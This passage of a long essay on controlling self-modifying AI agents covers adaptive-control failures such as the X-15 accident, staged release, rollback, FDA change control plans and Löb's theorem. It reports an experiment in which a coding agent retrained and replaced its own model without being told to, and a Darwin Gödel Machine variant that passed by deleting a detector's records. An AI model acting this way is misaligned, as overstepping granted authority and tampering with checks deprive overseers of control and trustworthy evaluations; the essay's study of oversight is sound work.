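*Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) compares three controllers in a 100-step simulation. The first did no deliberate probing, the second directed its probing at the quantities that mattered most for control, and the third added random variation to its input. Directed probing had the lowest total loss. The random variation slightly improved performance later, but not enough to make up for the loss it caused. The result comes from a single simulated system, but it agrees with the earlier example, in which information is worth gathering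 only if it leads to better decisions.

### Three ways to represent uncertainty

The calculations so far use one probability distribution over the possible effects. A system could instead consider a set of distributions and choose the action with the best result in the worst case. Or it could keep a single distribution but assign some probability to none of its models being right.

To compare these, suppose the agent's records support anything from 0.3 to 0.9 as the probability that the new rule is good. Judging by the worst case then means assuming 0.3. To allow for the possibility that none of its models is right, the agent might reserve a probability of 5 per cent for some unforeseen effect that would cost 20 days and that the test would not detect, and divide the other 95 per cent as before. With the test that is right 90 per cent of the time, the best choices are:

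| How the agent represents its uncertainty | Without rollback | Rollback limits any loss to 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution | Test first (0.81) | Adopt at once (1.1) |
| Set of distributions, judged by the worst case | Leave alone (0) | Test first (0.17) |
| One distribution, with 5% for an unforeseen effect | Leave alone (0) | Adopt at once (0.995) |

Worst-case reasoning and the allowance for unforeseen effects lead to the same choice without rollback, but to different choices with it. The test can detect a bad rule however likely bad rules are, so it helps an agent that is unsure of the probability. It does not protect against an effect that nobody thought to test for, but rollback still limits the damage. Without rollback, a 4 per cent chance of the unforeseen loss is enough to make testing and then adopting the rule worse than leaving the file alone.

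A single distribution works best when there is a good record of similar changes. If 70 of the last 100 such rules turned out well, 0.7 is a reasonable estimate, and planning for the worst case would mean giving up many improvements. Worst-case reasoning is more attractive when the records conflict and a mistake would do serious harm, but the result depends on which probabilities the designer includes in the set. If the lowest were 0.4, the agent without rollback would test the rule after all.

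A system that plans for the worst case may still need to experiment. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derives a controller for the case in which an opponent chooses both the disturbances and the unknown part of the system. The controller adds random variation to its input until it has enough data, then acts as if its best estimate were true. It already knows how the system moves on its own, so it has to learn only what the input does, which requires using the input. Similarly, the coding agent cannot learn what a new rule does by watching itself work under the old one.

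The figures for the unforeseen effect are the hardest to justify. Nobody can measure the probability of something they have not thought of, and once the agent assigns the effect a loss of 20 days, it becomes one more hypothesis in the distribution. Allowing for an unforeseen effect is most useful if it also leads the agent to check whether its observations fit any of its models and to make sure it can undo the change if they do not.

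### The X-15 accident

Aircraft have carried self-tuning controllers since around 1960, so engineers have long experience of how these controllers fail. Such a controller adjusts only a few numbers, but they determine how it responds from then on. One of the most important is the gain, which is how far the controller moves the aircraft's control surfaces for a given error. A high gain corrects errors quickly, but too high a gain makes the aircraft oscillate. The gain at which this happens changes with speed and air pressure.

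Both varied enormously for the X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Two of the three aircraft had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that set its own gains. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 monitored its own output for oscillations of about half a cycle per second. It lowered the gain when they exceeded a set level and otherwise raised it, which kept the gain as close to the limit as possible. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry.

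The X-15-3 made its 65th flight on 15 November 1967 with Major Michael Adams as pilot. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the events. Starting one minute after launch, electrical arcing from an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. Adams came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

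According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and landing after the spin, but the oscillation kept the MH-96 controller from reducing its pitch gain as the air grew denser. The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft turn off course because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo, and that the controller then caused the break-up.

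Barshi and colleagues put more of the blame on the equipment and on ground control. They say the electrical fault started the accident and structural loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They believe that switching off the MH-96 adaptive controller when Adams took manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation. Without the oscillation, the aircraft might have landed. They also think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had ended the mission when the first malfunctions appeared.

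Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. According to NASA (2015), they had considered the oscillation harmless within the control system, but it became dangerous in combination with the other failures. An estimate of expected loss that treats each fault separately will miss this kind of risk, even if its probabilities are accurate.

The managers also skipped a useful test. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, so they assumed it would be safe at any altitude. In thinner air, a high-voltage part in the motor caused the arcing. Barshi and colleagues list the failure to require environmental tests as an underlying cause and note that nobody considered the equipment critical to the flight. If the managers had calculated the test's value, they would have made the same mistake, because they would have given almost no weight to the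 possibility that the experiment could endanger the aircraft.

The accident is weak evidence of how often adaptive controllers fail. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as still the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### Instability that the models left out

In the 1970s, engineers developed adaptive controllers with mathematical proofs of stability. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these proofs depended on the unrealistic assumption that the designer knew certain facts about the controlled system's structure, including how its output responds to very fast changes in the input. Real systems always have some fast behaviour that the model leaves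 out, called unmodelled dynamics.

Rohrs and colleagues simulated a controller whose model treated the system as simple and smooth and left out its short lag. The controller adjusted one number that multiplied the command and another, the feedback gain, that multiplied the measured output. The researchers held the command constant and added a small, steady wave to the output as a disturbance. The output appeared to settle, but the feedback gain kept drifting until the system became unstable.

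The drift comes from the update rule, which changes the gain at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by a measured signal. Suppose the signal is *b* + *c* sin ω*t* and the error is *a* sin(ω*t* + φ), where ω is the frequency of the disturbance and φ is the shift between the two waves. The adjusted gain then contains the term

½*act* cos φ

This grows with time *t* for as long as the disturbance lasts, unless the waves are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. The rule treats every lasting error as the result of a wrong gain, so it keeps changing the gain even though no gain could remove the error completely.

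This danger does not appear in the controller's model, which leaves out the lag. Without the lag, the simulated system would be stable at any feedback gain, and a gain of 1 would match the desired behaviour exactly. With the lag, the system becomes unstable once the gain passes about 17, because corrections at a frequency of 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles per second) arrive half a cycle late and add to the error.

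A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance would make the system last four times as long. A controller that was going to fail could easily have passed a short test. The researchers concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence.

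These controllers acted on one set of estimates and did not weigh probabilities, so their failure does not directly refute the expected-value view. But if every model in the distribution had lacked the lag, neither weighing probabilities nor planning for the worst case among those models would have helped, because all of them would have predicted that a high gain was safe.

### How engineers made adaptation more robust

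Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two main ways researchers responded to these results. One was to vary the commands enough to reveal the right settings. A constant command cannot determine two numbers, because many pairs of values produce the same steady output, and a disturbance can push the controller from one pair to another. Varying the command is a form of probing, and it can itself cause harm. In the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, a command that varied at 16.1 radians per second made the system unstable, while a slightly larger one at 8 radians per second did not.

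The other response was to change the update rule. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) capped the adjusted gain. As the gain approaches the cap, the rule slows further increases and then stops them. They prove that the system's errors then stay bounded for any bounded command, under two conditions. The cap must be high enough to control every system the designer considers possible, and each of those systems must remain stable, despite the unmodelled dynamics, when the gain is held at the cap.

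Their conditions allow a wide range of caps for the lag that Rohrs and colleagues simulated. The system's own rate of growth or decay was −1. If the designer knows only that this rate lies between −1 and 1, the cap can be anywhere from just above 2 to about 13, below the 17 at which the simulated system became unstable. The cap limits the gain no matter what pushes it upward, but errors may still be large even though they are finite, and the theorem does not show that the controller learns the right gain. Annaswamy and Fradkov argue that this last limitation is often acceptable, because a controller can behave safely and follow its commands without learning the system's true parameters.

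The designer still has to know something about what the model leaves out. Nobody can tell whether a cap of 13 is safe without knowing how large the lag can be. According to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, finding practically useful stability margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after the theory's foundations were laid in the early 1980s. The thesis offers a solution for a class of linear systems whose internal state the controller can measure.

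Keeping each setting within safe limits may also not be enough if a system changes settings often. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that switching among controllers can cause instability even when each controller would be stable on its own. A supervisor therefore has to make sure both the controllers and the switches between them are safe.

Dydek and colleagues applied some of these ideas to the X-15. Their controller adds an adaptive layer to a set of gains designed in advance for different flight conditions. It also calculates how much of the error arises because the control surfaces have reached their limits, and ignores that part when adjusting its settings. In a simulation in which one control surface lost 80 per cent of its effect, the aircraft went out of control with a reconstruction of the MH-96 but recovered with the new design.

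Dydek and colleagues concluded that a modern controller would have completed all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. That is a lot to infer from one simulated fault, which was only a stand-in for the electrical disturbance. Their simulation also didn't reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the recovery from the spin that occurred in the real flight.

NASA used a similar layered design for the Space Launch System, its heavy rocket. An adaptive layer adjusts a controller whose gains engineers set before flight. This layer makes the controller respond more strongly when the rocket strays too far from its intended orientation, and less strongly when the layer detects unwanted oscillations. NASA kept the adaptive layer simple enough for engineers to check with classical stability analysis. In 2013, it tested the layer on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion on more than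 100 simulated trajectories.

Leaving the gains fixed would also have been risky. A review of launch-vehicle failures from 1990 to 2002 found that better guidance and control might have reduced the harm in over 40 per cent of those that began with a malfunction outside the control system.

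## The case for outside approval, staged release and rollback

Supporters of outside approval would treat every self-modifying system much as NASA treated its rocket's adaptive layer, which engineers kept simple and tested in advance. They argue that a system's assessment of its own changes is unreliable, because the fault that produced a bad change may also prevent the system from detecting it. An outside person or system should therefore evaluate each proposed change and decide whether to adopt it. Since outside evaluators can also be wrong, changes should be small, affect few users at first and be easy to reverse.

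Under this arrangement, the coding agent could still write its rule about testing only the edited file, but the rule would go into a draft. A separate service that the agent cannot edit would test the draft. Only that service or a person could copy the draft into the file that live runs load.

### From past cases to live work

The easiest test to run is replay, in which the candidate works through past cases. For each of last year's bugs, the testing service can restore the code as it was before the repair, let the agent work under the new rule, and then run the full test suite. This reveals breakages in other files that the agent would never see. Running hundreds of cases several times each also reduces the uncertainty from chance variation. But replay cannot cover kinds of work the company did not do last year. It also works poorly where the outcome depended on how people responded, because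 the record will not contain a user's answer to a question that the old version never asked.

To see how the candidate handles current work, the operator can run it in shadow mode. The candidate receives the same live tasks as the incumbent, and the operator records its output without applying it. This makes the test closer to real use without exposing users to the candidate's mistakes. However, it roughly doubles the computing needed, and the operator can't observe what effects the candidate's actions would have had. In a long task the two versions soon diverge, and the candidate then works on a copy of the code that nobody uses.

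Only real use shows the consequences, so the next step is a staged release, in which the candidate does a small share of the work and the incumbent does the rest. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 repairs a day for many companies, and the operator applies the new rule to a random 5 per cent of those repairs. The rule breaks another file in 2 per cent of the repairs it is used for, or about one a day. Customers take a week to notice a breakage and trace it to the agent, so the first report arrives after about eight days, when the rule has caused about 8 breakages. If the operator had released the rule everywhere at once, the first breakage would have come within an hour or two, but the report would still have taken a week, and by then there would have been about 141 breakages.

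A small release is most useful against harm that takes time to appear. If every breakage were noticed immediately, the operator could stop after the first one whether the release was small or large. A small release gives little protection if a single failure is already a disaster.

A small release also produces evidence slowly. Suppose the old version breaks another file in 1 per cent of repairs and the new one in 2 per cent. A significance test at the 5 per cent level needs about 2,300 repairs under each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the new version makes 50 repairs a day, that takes 46 days. Some problems, such as colleagues no longer running the full test suite each night, may not appear until the release is complete.

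Monitoring continues after full release, so it can detect a distribution shift that begins after adoption. To monitor the coding agent's rule, the outside service would have to run the full suite itself on a sample of repairs.

### What rollback can and cannot restore

Rollback limits the loss if a change is bad, but it does not reduce uncertainty about the change. The operator has to keep the whole old version, including its memory and tools, and decide beforehand which results will trigger a return to it. Someone also has to notice the problem. If a bad rule is in full use and breaks 20 files a day, a week's delay in noticing means 140 broken files. Restoring the old version in an hour instead of a day would save only about 19, so noticing the problem sooner helps more here than restoring the old version faster.

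Rollback gets harder as later changes accumulate. Suppose the agent adds a bad rule and then five good ones, each tested with the bad rule in place. Restoring the old file removes all six, while deleting only the bad rule leaves a combination that nobody has tested. Notes that the agent wrote under the bad rule may also stay in its memory and mislead the restored version.

Restoring an earlier version does not reverse what its successor did. Customers have already installed the faulty repair, and nobody can unsend an email. A backup may restore deleted data, but not anything recorded after the backup was made. Restoring the old file will not retrieve private information that has left the company. The company may also have lost a customer, or a month of repairs that the agent could have made under a better rule. A reviewer should therefore consider what the successor could do before anyone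 stops it, as well as how easily the file can be restored. The operator can reduce the risk by requiring separate approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting data, while the candidate is on trial.

### Approval that has to be renewed

An approval can also go out of date. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) defines assurance as providing evidence that a system meets its requirements. Engineers can gather some of this evidence before release, but a self-adaptive system later makes changes that engineers would once have made. Weyns and colleagues therefore want people and the system to keep producing evidence together for as long as the system exists.

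They set ten requirements for such a process. It must keep observing the sources of uncertainty and estimating their size, and people must be able to audit the evidence it produces. It must update the case for the system's safety before the system starts work that the previous case did not cover. For example, if a reviewer approved the coding agent's rule because few files in its projects depended on one another, that approval should lapse when the agent moves to the shared library.

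Assurance also requires evidence about its own process, including the tools and people involved. Weyns and colleagues list the person in the loop as a source of uncertainty, because people do not always act as the design assumes. Moving the decision outside the system therefore replaces doubt about the agent with doubt about the judge. This still helps if the judge stays the same from one change to the next, because the operator can then record how often the judge is right.

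Agent developers have not solved these problems. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of harnesses, the software around language models, lists two of them as open: how to improve a harness without making something else worse, and how people should oversee safety-critical actions.

### Approving medical updates in advance

Regulators of medical devices have had to decide how much review each update needs. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For software that improves through retraining, this could mean a new application for every important update. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA authorise specified future changes when it authorises the device, through a predetermined change control plan.

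FDA (2024) issued final recommendations on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a plan has three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. It also covers how often they may occur, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether they will be the same on every device.
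- **The modification protocol** covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance and install the update. It includes monitoring and the criteria for rollback.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the protocol exactly.

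One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of unstable patients the software detects falls no more than a set margin below the original device's. If the original detects 90 per cent and the margin is 2 points, the manufacturer must show that the new version detects more than 88 per cent. Detecting 89 per cent of 1,700 unstable patients in a test would not be enough, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 87.5 to 90.5. The same result among 4,700 patients would pass, with an interval from 88.1 to 89.9, even though the new version is probably slightly worse at detection. To keep such losses from adding up over several updates, FDA recommends comparing each version with the original device as well as with the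 previous version.

Changes that the plan does not list generally need a new application, even if they are improvements. If the retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot add that claim under the plan, because the plan contained no tests of predictions. In another example, a program that analyses skin lesions may run on more smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications, but using heat-sensing cameras or offering the program directly to patients would need a new application.

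A listed change also falls outside the plan if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. FDA's example is a company that retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different standard to judge correct answers. Most changes to the plan itself need a new application too, so a manufacturer cannot loosen the criteria on its own.

The manufacturer still runs the tests. If a change fails a test, FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not make the change, but allows another test if the manufacturer traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. A company under commercial pressure could interpret that exception too broadly. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, FDA can treat the device as adulterated or misbranded, which may lead to seizure or a court order.

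A reviewer could write a similar plan for the coding agent. The agent might be free to change which tests it runs for files that nothing else uses, provided the new rule passes a replay of 500 past bugs. A person would review any rule that affected the shared library or the replay itself. This would reduce reviews only for edits that someone could describe in advance, and people might not foresee many of the agent's most useful edits.

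Generative AI makes it harder to describe changes and their effects in advance, and FDA has not settled how to regulate devices that use it. In August 2026, the agency asked for public comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Meanwhile, change control plans are spreading. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to introduce such plans.

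### An agent that replaced its own model

Outside approval works only if the system cannot adopt a change without it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes experiments in which a coding agent retrained and replaced the model that powered it without being told to.

Irregular, an AI security company, used one copy of a model to run a coding agent and another to run an application that the agent maintained. The application translated ordinary requests into a query language that Irregular had invented, and at first it got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The request did not mention training or replacing a model. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had access to training tools, the model's weights and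 the means to deploy a new model.

The agent traced the errors to the shared model, retrained it and installed the result. The application and the agent's own future runs then used the new model. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application instead. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

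Retraining was a reasonable repair in this case, because the model could not already have known an invented language and the request did not specify a method. The experiment shows that an agent may change itself during ordinary maintenance, but not how often this happens at companies that use such agents.

Irregular emphasises that the full effects of such training are hard to determine. The retrained model also changed in ways unrelated to the repair, and those changes affected every service and agent that used it. A reviewer who tested only whether the application now translated queries correctly would have missed these other changes.

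An operator may have good reasons to let an agent train models and install software, but may never have approved the agent retraining its own model and installing the result. Irregular therefore recommends controlling both whether an agent may modify the model and how people evaluate and approve the result. For example, the operator could let the agent train a copy but allow only the operator to install it.

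### Slow reviewers and shared blind spots

Critics object that people review changes too slowly. Suppose the coding agent proposes 60 edits a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take 20 hours, but one reviewer has only 8. If the reviewer spends 8 minutes on each edit instead, they might catch 60 per cent of bad edits rather than 90. With six bad edits a day, the number getting through would rise from 0.6 to 2.4. If the reviewer keeps to 20 minutes, the queue grows by 36 edits a day, which delays good repairs as well as bad ones.

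Delay can do harm in medicine too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules, whether too strict or too loose, could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, which would benefit from faster approval, but patients who wait for a better device are still worse off for the delay.

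One reply is to save careful review for the changes that need it most. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports FDA's proposal to assess generative AI devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The coding agent's reviewer could judge edits by the same criteria. If an advance plan covered 40 of the 60 daily edits, careful review of the other 20 would take less than seven hours. The reviewer would then depend on the plan being right about which edits can skip careful review, and should check a sample of those edits.

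A second objection is that outside tests may miss the same bad changes as the system's own tests. Suppose each set of tests misses 10 per cent of bad changes. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of bad changes will pass both. But if the outside tests miss 60 per cent of the bad changes that the system's tests missed, 6 per cent will pass both. This could easily happen if the same model wrote both sets of tests, or if both used the same small program.

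Keeping the test outside the agent's control still prevents some failures. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the detector's records could not have done so if the records had been out of its reach. But to catch honest mistakes, the outside reviewer needs different evidence from the agent's, such as reports from users or the full test suite that the agent no longer runs. Staged release helps because real work may expose a problem that neither the agent nor the reviewer thought to test for.

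### Who approves changes at AI companies

The leading AI companies now automate much of the work of developing new models, which makes it harder to say what human approval means in practice. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's model research and development. Here, leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports that AI collaborates on 90 per cent of the work at Anthropic. It also cites an OpenAI employee who said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them.

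A researcher can direct or supervise research without approving each change. They may choose an experiment and read its results without seeing the edits that an AI system made to the training code in between. The figures of 26 and 90 per cent measure how much of the work AI does, not how often a person examines a change before it takes effect or whether that person has any evidence from a source other than the AI.

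Supporters of automation can reply that the public does not use experimental models, just as it does not use the versions in a search archive. A company could automate the experiments and still require a person to approve every release. That would protect users from a bad experimental model, but not necessarily from a misleading result that affects how the company trains the model it releases.

The companies also differ in how they describe the future role of people. OpenAI has announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. According to ABC News, it said that whether and how to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. Elon Musk said in March 2026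 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving his company xAI's Grok models. As AI systems take over more of the testing, people who approve a new model will have to rely more on evidence that its predecessors produced.

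## Can a system trust the reasoning of its changed self?

A system that adopts a successor hands over its later decisions, including those about further changes. It usually cannot predict these decisions, because a successor it could fully predict would hardly be an improvement, so it has to judge how the successor reasons. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one version of an agent as trusting another if the first would not want to modify the second when given the chance.

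### Löb's theorem

Suppose the coding agent adopts only changes it can prove to be safe. Let *T* be the axioms and rules of inference it uses, and let □φ mean "*T* contains a proof of φ". To trust *T* about φ is to accept □φ → φ, which means that if a proof of φ exists, φ is true. The logician Martin Löb published this theorem in 1955:

If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system cannot prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove the statement. This theorem applies to every system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

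Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ, and we add the axiom "φ is false". The enlarged system can prove that *T* does not prove φ. But adding "φ is false" to *T* produces a contradiction exactly when *T* proves φ, so the enlarged system can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, and therefore *T* proves φ.

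### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares apply the theorem to an agent with two parts. A suggester, which the agent does not trust, proposes an action and a proof. A verifier checks whether the proof is valid in *T* and whether it shows that the action is at least as good as a default, such as doing nothing. If the proof passes both checks, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the default. The designers can see that this agent does at least as well as the default, as long as the theorems of *T* are true.

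Now the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a faster copy that uses the same *T* and the same default. The agent would like to approve the copy by the argument its designers used:

1. The copy departs from the default only when it has a proof in *T* that its action is at least as good. The agent can establish this by reading the copy's code.
2. If *T* contains a proof that an action is at least as good, then the action is at least as good.
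3. So the copy does at least as well as the default.

The second step is □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only for actions that *T* already proves to be at least as good as the default. To cover every action the copy might take, *T* would have to prove that the default is the worst possible policy. A sensible agent has no such proof, so it rejects even a copy that differs from it only in speed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

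The obstacle blocks only one line of proof. The agent could check each of the copy's proofs itself, although it would then be doing the copy's work. It might also find a direct proof for a change that doesn't affect how it handles proofs, such as a faster routine for reading files.

Fallenstein and Soares show that a Gödel machine faces the same obstacle and a further one. The machine must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on without it, but it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it might later "prove" anything and happen to adopt the best possible policy. It cannot rule this out, so it cannot show that the rewrite is better than waiting. A rewrite that leaves the search for proofs unchanged may avoid this difficulty, because the machine could then make the same later discoveries with or without the rewrite.

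### The button that nobody presses

Adding the missing trust to *T* as an axiom would make *T* inconsistent. When φ is "0 = 1", the axiom amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent, and a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the harm this could do. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, it will then either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so it decides to wait. The agent reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

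This is the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses standard set theory (ZFC) avoids the paradox and presses the button, because the Löbian obstacle stops it from relying on its later self. A remedy for the obstacle therefore has to allow some trust in successors without allowing the paradox. One attempt replaced proofs with probabilities and led to almost the same paradox.

### Partial ways out

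The simplest remedy is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent using *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches *T*₀ and can no longer approve a successor this way.

A designer could start at *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead. The argument from accumulated risk would still hold at each level, because if the axioms at the top are true, so are all the weaker sets below. But the designer has to choose the number of rewrites in advance, and a trivial rewrite that needs this argument uses up a level just as a redesign does. The last version has no level left for another such rewrite, even if nothing is wrong with its reasoning.

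Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, where each theory can prove that the next is trustworthy about certain claims. Because the sequence is infinite, the rewrites never have to stop. The claims must be that something holds at every time, and a computer must be able to check each case. One such claim is "The agent answers every bug report within a week." Changing "within a week" to "eventually" would disqualify it, because no finite check could refute it. "Someone will press the button eventually" is excluded for a related reason, so the agent cannot use this kind of trust to justify procrastinating. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put comparisons of expected reward into the permitted form when the rewards are computable and later ones count for less.

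Another approach is to restrict what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, which makes it an assistant that looks for proofs. For a self-modifying system, this could mean barring it from rewriting certain parts of its code. The coding agent could then improve the program that searches for proofs but not the one that acts on them, which is the part it must trust most.

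Some logicians change the account of belief. Löb's theorem requires positive introspection, which for belief means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) constructs a logic without that condition. Its agents believe something only if they find it reasonable that they know it, but they need not be confident that they know it. This gives a consistent model of a modest agent. It is less useful for a verifier that relies on ordinary formal proofs, because if *T* proves a statement, *T* can also prove that it does, so the condition holds automatically.

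### How logical induction trusts its later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of requiring certainty. It revises these probabilities each day, while a slower process of deduction produces theorems. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking a limited sum.

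For example, suppose the price of a statement that nobody can prove or refute approached zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. The trader could buy unlimited shares without spending more than the dollar, so a logical inductor's price for such a statement cannot approach zero.

A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to claims about its own later probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, starts with a weak form of agreement in which the reasoner's present probability roughly equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. A reasoner can meet this condition without trusting its later self. Suppose it assigns 0.5 to a statement and expects to assign 0 later if the statement is true and 1 if it is false. The average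 is 0.5, as required, but the reasoner expects its later self to be wrong every time.

Trust would require something more like this:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≥ *p*

With *p* = 0.95, a reasoner that learned it would later be more than 95 per cent sure of φ would become at least 95 per cent sure of φ now. No good reasoner can do this for every statement. Let χ be the statement "my later probability for χ will be below 0.95". A reasoner that learns its later probability for χ will be above 0.95 can see that χ is false.

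Garrabrant and colleagues therefore blur the threshold. Let *W* be 0 when the later probability is at most *p*, 1 when it is at least *p* + δ, and rise steadily in between. Let the indicator 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. They prove that, with an error that vanishes over time,

E_now[1(φ) × *W*] ≥ *p* × E_now[*W*]

In other words, the reasoner expects that statements it will later consider very probable will be true at least as often as those probabilities imply. The blurring handles χ because χ's later probability settles so close to 0.95 that its exact value is needed to tell whether it is above or below.

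The guarantee holds only in the long run. A logical inductor would still meet the definition if someone set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its beliefs on any particular day. The known algorithm is also very inefficient and does not choose actions. The most important limit for self-modification is that the later reasoner is the same algorithm after more thought. This is like the coding agent deferring to what it would conclude after another hour's work. The theorem does not cover deferring to a version with a rewritten method of reasoning.

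### Expecting to believe something later

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But an agent that relies on probabilities loses a useful property of proofs, which is that a valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns. This property lets a verifier accept a proof from a suggester it does not trust. With probabilities, the coding agent might be 95 per cent sure of a rule after seeing ten successful trials, then only 20 per cent sure after learning that the suggester left out thirty failures. Yudkowsky gives this difference in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* as one reason his work with Herreshoff did not solve the probabilistic case.

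Philosophers had already asked how a person's present beliefs should relate to the beliefs they expect to hold later. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle:

P_now(*A* | P_later(*A*) = *r*) = *r*

The present probability should therefore equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. If the coding agent thinks tomorrow's tests are equally likely to leave it 60 or 20 per cent sure that a rule is safe, it should be 40 per cent sure today.

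Van Fraassen defended the reflection principle with a Dutch book argument, claiming that a bookmaker could sell anyone who violates it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) finds that this argument depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without them, an agent can violate reflection and still avoid a sure loss if it updates by conditionalization, replacing P(*A*) with P(*A* | *e*) after learning *e*. An agent that updates in any other way remains exposed to a sure loss. A successor's updating rule is therefore better to examine than how closely its beliefs match the incumbent's forecast.

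In 1991 David Christensen objected with the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone about to take it should not conclude that they will be able to fly just because they will be sure of it tomorrow. Forgetting provides a similar counterexample. A person who ate eggs this morning will probably be unsure in a year whether they did, but that gives them no reason to be unsure today.

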